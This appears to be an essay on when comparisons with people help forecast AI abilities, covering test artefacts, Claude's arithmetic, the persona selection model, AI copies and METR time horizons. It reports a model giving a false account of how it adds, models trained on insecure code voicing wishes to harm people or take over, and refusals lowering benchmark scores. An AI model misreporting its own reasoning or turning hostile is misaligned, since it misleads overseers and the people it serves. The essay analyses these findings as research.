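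In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found an auxiliary factor in tests of grammar. A researcher can show a model "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better, or check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Models often did better when tested the second way. Answering the question requires making explicit judgments about grammar as well as following its rules. Many people, including young children, can follow the rules without being able to make such judgments, so a wrong answer doesn't show that a model hasn't learned the grammar.

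In Lakretz and colleagues' test of nested sentences, the models did not get the training that people received. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, they caught up. They also succeeded on sentences nested more deeply than those in the human test, which makes it less likely that the examples had taught them the grammar. And if a few examples count as teaching for a model, the people's training should count as teaching too.

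Researchers have found it harder to settle what letter puzzles show. If ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models did as well as people or better on puzzles of this kind. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet. If it begins X Y L K W B F Z, and XYL changes to XYW, then KWB should change to KWZ. The models did much worse on these puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

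Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting along an unfamiliar list, which models did badly at the time unless they could run a program. People have to count too, but they can look back at the list and point. Millière and Rathkopf think this difference could explain the result. The disagreement is partly about what analogy includes. For Webb, the ability lies in seeing that the last letter moves two places, and counting is a separate skill. Lewis and Mitchell were testing whether models could apply a familiar relation to unfamiliar material, and a reasoner who can apply it only to the usual alphabet has a rather limited ability. Giving the model a counting tool is fair as long as it still has to work out the rule itself.

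A model may also fail because it hasn't done enough computing. In one experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe, a small model had to decide what was too big when someone needed larger jars for some glow sticks. The researchers limited how many times the model could repeat an internal processing step. On this same question, the same model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

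Auxiliary oversight can also affect tests of work. In the first RLI tests, according to Brand and Burnham, agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software, though the freelancers had taken 29 hours on average. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their work. These changes probably caused some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. They don't explain all of it, because Opus 4.8 had the same time and software as Fable 5 in July and scored only 8.3%, though its budget was smaller.

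Anyone can blame a failure on an auxiliary factor, since some condition of the test could always have been better. Millière and Rathkopf would call a factor auxiliary only if the failure comes from parts of the system other than those that produce its successes. A critic can ask the model's defender to name the obstacle, remove it and leave the rest of the task unchanged. The result may not matter to someone deciding whether to use a model today, because a model that can't open a client's files is useless to that client whatever the reason. It should matter a lot to a forecaster, because developers can often supply a missing tool or more time within months, and a forecaster who mistook the lack of either for a lack of ability will be surprised.

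### Adding without carrying

Critics can also go wrong when a model succeeds, by dismissing its ability because its method isn't human. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, with a hypothetical model that adds by an unfamiliar procedure, and researchers at Anthropic have described a real model that does so.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It uses parallel paths, one of which estimates the sum while another works out that its last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. If the estimate puts the sum somewhere from 88 to 97, only 95 fits. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

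Using a table of last digits is very different from remembering whole answers, though a mechanistic chauvinist would still say that Claude isn't really adding. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits needs only 100, and schoolchildren memorise much the same one. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude using its last-digit component outside arithmetic questions too, for instance to work out the year of a journal from its volume number. This is good evidence that the method is general, because the material is so unlike a sum.

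Claude's false account of how it adds is a separate problem, because it doesn't help predict which sums Claude will get wrong. Teachers ask pupils to show their working so that they can predict how the pupils will do on the next problem. People are often wrong about how they think, but a child who writes a small 1 above the tens column has usually carried it. Claude, however, learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately.

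### Is human thought the only yardstick?

Someone could still object that people are the only undisputed case of thinking that runs on language, so models have to meet the human standard. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting list, but treat them as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds", which researchers use to decide what to look for, not as conditions that everything must meet. A researcher might look for memory in a model, find something that stores information but works differently from human memory, and change the idea of memory to fit. After enough changes, the list might no longer resemble the human one.

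Millière and Rathkopf would also define abilities by the procedure a system follows rather than what it is made of, because they want questions about models' abilities to depend on evidence. If the definition of an ability includes how brains carry it out, no computer can ever have that ability, and no experiment is needed to show it.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, are more concerned with the assumptions researchers start from. They examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models are common and becoming more so. They question, for example, whether models should take tests meant for people and whether they must reason in ordinary language. The model in the glow-stick experiment did its extra thinking without producing any words, so a researcher who expected reasoning to appear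 as sentences would have missed it.

A list of human abilities can also leave researchers unprepared for failures that people don't have. For example, nobody checks whether a lawyer can still read a contract when its line spacing changes. To make the list a useful search template, researchers have to add the known ways machines fail, which they learn by studying machines.

### When an unfamiliar method is a fragile one

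Mechanistic chauvinists are right that a strange method is sometimes a bad one. A method is fragile if it depends on something that accompanies the right answer in the test but not elsewhere. For example, GPT-4 can decode a cipher with a shift of 13 but not 12, even though the size of the shift shouldn't matter to anyone who understands the cipher.

To find such weaknesses, a tester can change things that ought to make no difference. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, explain why simply repeating the test won't reveal them. The standard theory of human testing assumes that

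observed score = true score + random error.

The errors average out to zero, so a pupil who takes enough versions of an exam will average close to the true score. For a model, Jo and Wilson add further terms:

observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error.

Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time across all the natural ways of asking it, but 95% of the time with the exam's wording. A tester who runs that wording a thousand times will get a result very close to 95%, and will confidently overestimate how well the model does on the question in general. Most benchmarks have only one wording for each question. Asking the question in 20 different ways would give a much better estimate from far fewer runs.

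People's test performance also depends on wording. In a 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox, almost no students could work out which cards to turn over to test an abstract rule, but about three quarters could when a rule with the same logic concerned the legal drinking age. If any sensitivity to wording showed a lack of competence, most people would lack competence in simple logic. A fair test has to measure how much wording affects both people and machines, and check whether the wordings that cause trouble are likely to come up in use.

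Testers can also predict where an unfamiliar method should fail, and test it there. Claude's rough estimate has to narrow the sum to about ten numbers. For a sum near 95, that allows an error of about 5% either way. For a sum near 95 million, the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in 20 million. A pupil using the school method, by contrast, repeats the same small step for more columns. So a model that relied on Claude's method alone should be reliable on short sums but not on long ones. It could still do long sums by writing out the columns, which is one reason to test it both with and without room to write out its steps.

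The kind of mistake a model makes can also help show how it adds. A child who forgets to carry will say that 36 and 59 make 85. Forgetting to carry always makes the answer too low, and it affects only sums that need carrying. A bad rough estimate could produce either 85 or 105, and could also get 32 plus 54 wrong, where nothing needs carrying. A few hundred sums might be enough to tell the two methods apart without looking inside the model.

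Researchers can sometimes look inside a machine, which is more direct than giving it a test. In 2022 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. The network developed a general method but kept failing on new sums because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its results improved once training had removed those answers. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the network could only repeat memorised answers, but a researcher who looked inside could have predicted the improvement.

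Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a neat mechanism in a large model that contributes little to its answers. To check, they have to switch off or alter the mechanism and see whether the answers change as expected. That takes a lot of work even for short prompts, and Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For a job like redesigning a bathroom, testers still have to judge the model's method mainly by changing the brief and seeing what it produces.

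## What the picture of AI as one capable person leaves out

Many forecasters describe future AI as a kind of person instead of using tests. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected more computing power, better algorithms and the change from chatbots to agents to bring another jump of that size by 2027. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could take on like a new hire and leave to work on a project alone for weeks.

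Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares AI to many geniuses rather than one. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* imagined millions of copies of one model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* asked readers to picture 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thought such AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. Fortune (2026) reports his warning that such AI might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

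Such pictures turn abstract scores into predictions about jobs. A manager who expects a new remote worker can ask which posts to leave unfilled, which passwords to hand over and who will check the work, but can't do much with a model's score of 57% on a scale of general intelligence. Rock and Talamàs (2025) use Amodei's picture in the same way, asking how firms would compete if every field had a data centre full of geniuses. Anyone can also see when the predictions turn out wrong. By the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees, Aschenbrenner's remote worker had still not arrived in November 2026.

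The school grades are the weakest of these comparisons. A critique in Lawfare calls the high-schooler claim a leap of faith and points out that Aschenbrenner uses it as a baseline. GPT-4 knew far more law than any high-schooler, yet it failed at some simple ciphers. Grades also come in a fixed order, and people can guess fairly well what a 16-year-old will be able to do at 22, but only because they have seen others grow up. Because children stop growing up when they become adults, a reader may also assume that AI progress will stop at that level. Aschenbrenner expected it to continue, with hundreds of millions of human-level AIs speeding up research.

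### Why chatbots act like people

Asking what sort of person would behave as a chatbot does often works surprisingly well for predicting what else it will do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit others with the basic idea. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to represent what the people in it want and believe. The first stage of training therefore produces something like an author who can write many characters. In the later stage, developers reward helpful answers, which selects and refines one character, the Assistant.

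This account makes sense of some odd experimental results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The two behaviours have no technical connection, but a person who secretly puts security holes in a client's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and human writing reflects this. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully.

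Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's internal activity after similar training and found a pattern that also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. They could strengthen or suppress the misbehaviour by turning this pattern up or down. This is close to the kind of connection Bartha requires of a good analogy. A link between two human traits carries over to the model because the model learned it from people.

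The account supports predictions about an assistant's character, but not about its abilities. Marks and colleagues expect the assistant to have human-like intentions, which the model may carry out badly. For example, a model that is good at advanced mathematics has claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They attribute this to the limits of the "author", just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a convincing chemist. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because almost any inhuman behaviour could be attributed to the author's limits.

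Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If the coin landed heads, Claude would get a probability problem, which it tends to prefer. If it landed tails, Claude would be asked to help poison a city's water. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, the same model before its later training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences affected the text even though the user was the one speaking. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles whether the model has goals of its own. They also think much larger amounts of later training could make the account less useful, although they noticed no such decline in 2025.

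### What a person cannot do

A chatbot with a human character can still do things no person can, such as working in a million places at once. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than other animals. Someone who pictures AI as a genius is thinking mainly of quality, but a large enough group of ordinary minds might achieve as much.

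Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that even people who expect human-level AI soon make this mistake. He thinks they imagine everyone having a very smart assistant and forget that software can run in many places at once. His essay describes a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. Google can't hire a second Jeff Dean, one of its most celebrated engineers, but it could copy an equally skilled AI, along with everything that AI had learned. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together.

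Copying makes very broad training affordable too. No company would pay for an employee to study every relevant science and read decades of business cases, because the employee would retire before finishing. If the same education cost $1 billion for an AI, a company running a million copies would pay $1,000 per copy. Patel also imagines a central "mega-Sundar", named after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, which learns from what all the copies see, whereas a human chief executive has to rely on summaries of what 200,000 employees are doing.

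Successful firms of this kind could also reproduce. Patel takes this point from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. An automated firm could copy its staff and its way of working, change a few things and see which version made more money.

Patel gave a 25% chance that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He expects copies to have almost no misunderstandings or conflicts of interest, but copies also share the same faults. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the errors in a report. Two people who miss errors independently will both miss about 1% of them, while any number of copies that overlook exactly the same errors will still miss 10%. Giving the copies different information or instructions should help somewhat. Shared faults also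 make fraud easier, because a message that fools one copy may fool all of them.

Marks and colleagues mention that fiction has few characters who coordinate with many copies of themselves, or who are comfortable without lasting memories. A model that learned its character from human writing therefore has few examples to follow where its situation differs most from a person's. They suggest adding such examples to the training text.

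### Counting copies and work

Steinhardt (2023) made an earlier attempt to quantify these advantages in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, which extended existing trends to a hypothetical 2030 model. He estimated that people think at about 380 words a minute and measured GPT-4's output at 370. He expected the 2030 model to be five times as fast as people, with a range from half to 20 times human speed.

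To estimate the number of copies, he assumed that a developer could use the chips that trained a model to run it:

copies = available computing ÷ computing per copy.

Training GPT-3 took about as much computing as generating 9 × 10¹¹ tokens, the pieces of words that models process. There are about 1.33 tokens in a word, so a copy working day and night at human speed would generate about 266 million tokens a year. The computing used for training could therefore have produced about 3,400 years of work. For a model in 2030, Steinhardt forecast that this figure would be 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If training took 1.2 years, the same chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. He thought that at least a million copies could share what they learned by combining the changes to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. That would give them about 2,500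 years of experience per day, though much of it would be repetitive.

A rough formula for the work they could do is

output = copies × speed × share of the work that can run in parallel.

However, a copy that runs five times as fast needs about five times as much computing per second, so the same chips can run only a fifth as many copies. Steinhardt wrote that a 2030 model could do the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, but this requires enough chips to run 1.8 million copies at five times human speed. On chips that can run 1.5 million copies at human speed, the work would take 1.2 years.

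Very high speeds reduce total output even more. Steinhardt calculated that a developer could replace k³ copies with a single copy that runs k² times as fast. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, and total output falls by four fifths. A developer with 1.8 million copies at five times human speed could instead run 14,400 at 125 times human speed. In 2.4 months, each copy would do 25 years of thinking instead of one, but together they would do 360,000 years of work instead of 1.8 million.

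A smaller group working for longer might still get further on some problems. Steinhardt estimates that the United States has about 3,000 mathematicians, who would need 600 years to do 1.8 million years of work. Over those centuries they could build on one another's results. Copies that each work for the equivalent of a year have much less opportunity to do so, however many there are.

The formula is also too optimistic for a single project in which one step has to wait for another. Suppose a drug project would take one scientist 100 weeks. Ninety of those weeks are for reading and analysis, which many copies can divide between them, and the other ten are for growing cells in a laboratory. With 1,000 copies at five times human speed, the formula gives

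1,000 × 5 × 0.9 = 4,500,

or the output of 4,500 scientists. The copies would get through the 90 weeks of reading and analysis in about three hours, but the cells would still need ten weeks. The project would finish only about ten times sooner, and a million copies would save at most another three hours.

If the last ten weeks were spent on a chain of reasoning instead, more copies still wouldn't help. Computer engineers call this limit on parallel work Amdahl's law. Faster copies would help, though. At five times human speed, the chain would take two weeks, and the whole project would finish nearly 50 times sooner. The formula works better for a call centre, where each caller's question is a separate job.

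Steinhardt warned about similar limits. Experiments take time, and the model would be bad at some things people find easy. He also guessed that it could work for only several human-equivalent days before someone had to correct it, which at five times human speed would mean a correction every few hours. He therefore described it as a "sped-up worker" with an unusual set of skills rather than a "sped-up human".

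### Thirty thousand agents and half a million lines

In 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its internal platform, yet it had seen no sustained doubling of its research pace. If each agent were a capable researcher and they could all work in parallel, the lack of a doubling would be very hard to explain. By Amdahl's law, if the agents did their share of the work almost instantly, a speedup of less than two would mean that the steps they didn't shorten had taken more than half of the original time. People may still have to decide what to try, and experiments may have to wait for chips. Many of the agents may also be doing small chores, which would make the number of agents running a poor measure of how many researchers they could replace.

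AI agents sped up one large software project much more. Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a full year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines. He did it in 11 days using an early version of Claude Fable 5.

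Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Within about two minutes the agents were interfering with one another. One temporarily removed unsaved changes from the shared files, another put them back, and a further command discarded changes. Sumner banned these commands and divided the work among four separate copies of the project, with 16 agents on each. Someone picturing a single brilliant programmer would not have planned for this interference, though anyone who has managed a team might have.

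At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, they could have written a million lines, roughly the size of the finished change, in 13 hours, or about 5% of the 11 days the project took. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI*, the translation took about two days, and fixing some 1,600 errors that stopped it from compiling took another 12 hours. Much of the remaining time was spent getting the program to work and pass its tests. The 64 agents could write much faster than people, and they finished the project in about a 33rd of the year that Sumner expected a small team to need.

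The job also suited the agents unusually well. They could translate many files at once, and they had a more precise description of the right answer than most research projects have. The old program already did everything the new one had to do, and its tests, which made a million separate checks, worked equally well on either version.

Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change without the first copy's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume it was wrong. They found errors that the compiler had missed, including one that would have released the same memory twice. So identical copies can catch some of each other's mistakes when they have different information and instructions. The tests could catch mistakes that all the copies might share.

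Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and nobody can check his estimate of a year. But the translation works well enough to use. Willison (2026) searched the installed version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files. He concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

### Learning on the job

Copying an AI also copies whatever it can't do. In June 2025, five months after his essay on automated firms, Patel argued that human employees are valuable partly because they get steadily better at a job by doing it, and that AI still lacked this ability, called continual learning. He had tried using language models for work on his podcast, for instance to tidy transcripts and choose clips. They did these jobs passably, but he had no good way to teach them to do better. A human editor would have learned from his corrections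 and from seeing which clips people liked.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at their first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. Suppose a new employee starts at 40% of an experienced worker's output and improves by 10 percentage points a month. After three months, the employee will overtake a model that stays at 70%. A test on the first day would favour the model, and so would a forecast that treated the model as a permanent new hire.

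In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also said that an agent should be like an employee or intern. He said people don't give agents such jobs because agents can't do them yet, citing their weak computer use, lack of general intelligence, and inability to reliably remember what they are told. He thought fixing all this would take about a decade. His years at Tesla had taught him that getting from an impressive demonstration to a reliable product is slow, because each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before.

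Both were judging the models of 2025, and some of their complaints about programming may be out of date, given the Bun port. A model may not need to learn as a person does if it can read enough before it starts. Many models can take in a million tokens at once, which is about 750,000 words, or about 52 hours of reading for a person at 240 words a minute. A developer can also add notes from earlier sessions. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* lists memory and continuous learning among the functions that AI may be missing, but calls this debatable because ChatGPT already has a form of memory.

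Sumner's method somewhat resembled Patel's saxophone lesson, and it worked. When agents made mistakes, he had Claude change their instructions so that later agents wouldn't repeat the mistakes. But rules for translating one programming language into another are easy to write down, and tests could show whether the agents had followed them. An editor's sense of what will interest listeners is much harder to write down. People also need far fewer examples than models do to learn most things. Continual learning should therefore be most valuable in jobs where experienced workers can't fully explain what they know.

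Patel and Karpathy expected different outcomes once AI has the missing abilities. Patel guessed that by 2032 an AI might learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Its copies could then work in every part of the economy and pool what they learned, so it might quickly become superintelligent even if researchers did not improve its algorithms further. Karpathy expected AI to spread gradually, as computers did, with economic growth staying at about its usual 2% a year.

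## How to decide whether a human comparison will help

Patel and Karpathy both compared AI with a new employee but reached very different forecasts. Much of their disagreement must therefore come from what they assumed about machines. A forecaster can make such assumptions explicit in eight steps.

1. State the question precisely enough that people could later agree on whether the forecast was right.
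2. Identify how the question uses the human case: as a proof of possibility, a unit of measurement, a threshold or a model of behaviour.
3. Write down the bridging assumption.
4. Ask what makes the assumption true of people, and whether the same cause is present in the machine.
5. Look for a measurement of how well the comparison has predicted what machines do.
6. Name the human sample: who the people are, what they know and what conditions they worked under.
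7. List the known differences between these people and the machine, and note which way each one moves the answer.
8. Compare the result with estimates that start from something other than people.

The decision depends mostly on steps 4 and 5. If the cause is missing from the machine and nobody has measured a link, the forecaster should drop the comparison. If somebody has measured a link, the forecaster can use it for similar tasks and systems, even if nobody can explain it. If the cause seems to be present but nobody has measured a link, the comparison gives one rough estimate to set beside others. A forecaster who only wants to show that an ability is possible doesn't need a track record, because one human brain with that ability is enough to show it.

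A measurement can also show that a human comparison helps with some decisions but not others. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long jobs in ordinary computer programs, grouped by how long a person should need. A job counts as hard if the five models tested earned less than 30% of the available credit on average. By that measure, 76.3% of the jobs that should take a person more than two hours were hard, but so were 44.4% of the jobs that should take less than half an hour. A manager could use human time to guess which of two jobs an agent is more likely to fail, but not to identify jobs that are safe to hand over.

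Step 7 is useful even when nobody knows how large the differences are. If every known difference would delay the predicted date, the uncorrected prediction is a reasonable guess at the earliest date.

### How much weight to give people

By step 8 a forecaster may have several estimates that disagree. Steinhardt combined such estimates by giving each anchor a weight. Current machine learning got 4, complex systems 3, thought experiments 2, evolution 0.5, the economy 0.4 and humans 0.3, while corporations, biological systems and non-human animals shared another 0.5. Humans therefore get about 3% of the total weight of 10.7. If the human comparison pointed to 2030 and everything else to 2040, including it would make the average a little over three months earlier.

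Steinhardt gave humans so little weight because they are a single example, and he trusted broad classes more. He called his weights imperfect and said the right ones depend on the question. He was mainly criticizing people who rely almost entirely on current systems or almost entirely on thought experiments.

A commenter objected that the weights mean little without a specific question and the feature of the anchor that bears on it. The commenter compared assigning them to asking "On a scale of 1-10, how pro-Israel am I?", which might make a person worse at answering factual questions about Israel. Someone agreed in reply that specific disagreements are better to discuss, but defended the list as a quick way to expose unspoken disagreements.

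The objection seems right for anyone making a forecast. The human comparison should get nearly all the weight on whether a physical system can learn to talk from 100 million words, because humans do it, but almost none on how much electricity data centres will use in 2030. It is also unclear which weight METR's time horizons should get, since they measure current AI systems by how long tasks take people.

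### Listing several analogies

Daniel Kahneman once worked with a small team to design a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal. Kahneman then asked one of them, who had a lot of experience with curricula, to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of such teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Their project took eight years.

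Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell this story and test whether other experts benefit from the same kind of prompting. They suspected that people usually find one analogy that supports their forecast and then stop looking. In their method, an expert lists as many analogies as possible, notes how each resembles and differs from the case being forecast, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and says which of the possible outcomes it points to. Someone else then follows a fixed rule and forecasts the outcome of the most similar analogy. For a hostile takeover bid in telecommunications, one expert listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3), so the forecast was the outcome of the bank takeover.

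The experts forecast the outcomes of eight real conflicts that the researchers had mostly disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. Experts' unaided judgment was right 32% of the time, and forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. The fixed rule also helped. In the 22 cases where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, and the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

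Most of the improvement came from experts who thought of more than one analogy. Forecasts from a single analogy were right 38% of the time, compared with 56% for two or more. When the expert also had direct experience of the closest analogy, 60% were right, though there were only 23 such forecasts. Experts who can recall several similar disputes may also know more about disputes, which could explain part of the difference. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random.

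Later work on government policy found less benefit. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked 55 experts to predict the take-up of two schemes, a subsidy for students' laptops and a programme that taught parents about internet safety. Listing and rating analogies improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgment. Five experts who pooled their analogies over dinner improved on unaided judgment by 54.4%, but they were a single group answering five questions. Green and Armstrong had found no gain from collaboration. An earlier thesis, *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies* (2011), found that the number of analogies an expert recalled did not seem to affect accuracy.

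These results carry over only partly to AI. A new strike resembles old strikes because people are on both sides, and the experts know how the old ones ended. Nobody has watched a society acquire machines that match people at everything, and cases such as the brain, chess programs or the spread of electricity each resemble that event in only a few respects, so experts would have little basis for rating the similarity. Forecasters who follow the top-rated analogy might also end up choosing humans every time, because that is the case people know best. The evidence is more relevant to narrower questions that have past cases with known outcomes, such as how quickly firms will adopt a new model. For the larger questions, it mainly gives forecasters a reason to write down several analogies, rather than only the human one, before settling on a number.

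### When will AI finish month-long software projects?

Suppose a manager wants to know when a model will have an even chance of completing a self-contained software task that takes a skilled person a month, or 167 working hours. This question uses human working time to measure the length of the task. The comparison assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. At least one reason applies to both people and machines, which is that a longer task offers more chances to go wrong.

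Comparing AI with humans by task length has an unusually good record. In METR's original data, the time a task took humans predicted AI success well, although no task was close to a month long. The human times came from contractors and other skilled people who were new to the code.

METR updated its chart in November 2026, in the post by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If this is METR's usual 50% horizon, month-long tasks are a little over two doublings away. The table counts from November 2026 and gives dates for both that rate and the older one, a doubling every seven months. It assumes that 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons, and that a contractor takes ten times as long as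 someone who maintains the code. Both figures are within the ranges that Kwa and colleagues found.

| What the manager wants | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance on a month of a contractor's work | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| An 80% chance on a month of a contractor's work | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| An 80% chance on a month of a maintainer's work | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |

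So the manager's definition of "finish" matters about as much as the rate of progress. The date in the bottom row may be too late, because the factor of ten comes from a few short jobs. Newcomers have time to learn the code on a long project, so the gap between them and maintainers should be smaller there.

Other differences would delay all of these dates for ordinary projects. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and models may have trained on tasks like METR's public ones. Faster AI research would bring the dates forward, though the 3.6-month rate may already include some of that speedup.

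Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, rather than METR's tasks, and argues that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. Naam also finds that this gap is growing, whereas a fixed gap would only shift the dates. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, even the dates in the right-hand column are too early for messy work. However, staff may give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement in data from real use.

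Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on GDPx, the test of realistic work in 11 fields. The best score of 12% therefore reflects refusals as well as ability. Software engineering is also just one of the 11 fields, so the result doesn't change the software dates much.

The human comparison helps here because it gives a fairly narrow range for clearly specified projects and shows a manager what else to find out about the rest.

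### Can a model that miscounts letters prove theorems?

Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", but a model that makes this mistake may still be able to prove a theorem. To rule that out, we would have to assume that anything that fails at a task people find easy will also fail at one they find hard. This is a good assumption about human adults, because someone who can't count the letters in a written word probably can't read or can't count, and a mathematician needs to do both.

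A language model can fail for a different reason, which is that it receives text as tokens. The word "strawberry" may arrive in two or three pieces instead of ten letters. To count the r's, the model must have learned how each piece is spelled, much as a person who hears the word has to know how to spell it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this splitting of text, the format of the prompt and limits on output among the things that can affect a model's performance. It compares their effect to a child failing a test of false beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question.

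A tester can check this by putting spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model then counts correctly, the splitting of words into tokens was an auxiliary factor, and it should rarely matter for proofs because few depend on how words are spelled. If the model still miscounts, the tester has better reason to suspect that it can't keep track of a list, which would matter in a long proof.

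Models have often failed at easy sums while getting hard ones right, which is also evidence against the inference. The known differences also affect the two tasks in opposite ways. Tokens make letters harder for a model, while training on problems whose solutions a computer can check has made theorems easier. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training.

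A better way to answer the question is to give models theorems to prove. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Their proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is one newsletter's account, and it credits a person as well as the model. A computer check also can't confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend by the hypothesis. But models had already won gold medals at academic olympiads, which is enough to reject the inference from miscounted letters.

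The miscounting is still worth knowing about for other purposes, such as deciding which tasks to give an AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives instructions for deciding whether a person or an AI should answer a test question. Questions that require choosing an approach go to the AI, and those that require carefully following a set procedure go to the person. Under this rule, a user might sensibly ask a model for a proof and ask a colleague to check a list of serial numbers.

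### How fast would a laboratory staffed by AI researchers advance?

A forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research needs a measure and a starting point. The measure could be how many times faster a company's models would improve if AI did all the researchers' work, and the starting point could be the same company with only human researchers. Forecasters usually picture each copy of the AI as a colleague, using people as a model of how the AI would behave. To get from that picture to a forecast, they assume that progress grows in proportion to the number of colleagues. A million copies working at five times human speed would then count as five million researchers, and the forecast would be explosive progress.

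AIs doing research could divide up work as people do, but Amdahl's law would limit them too. They would have to wait for chips and experiments, and would use some of those chips themselves. The calculation therefore needs a correction for the steps that adding workers can't shorten.

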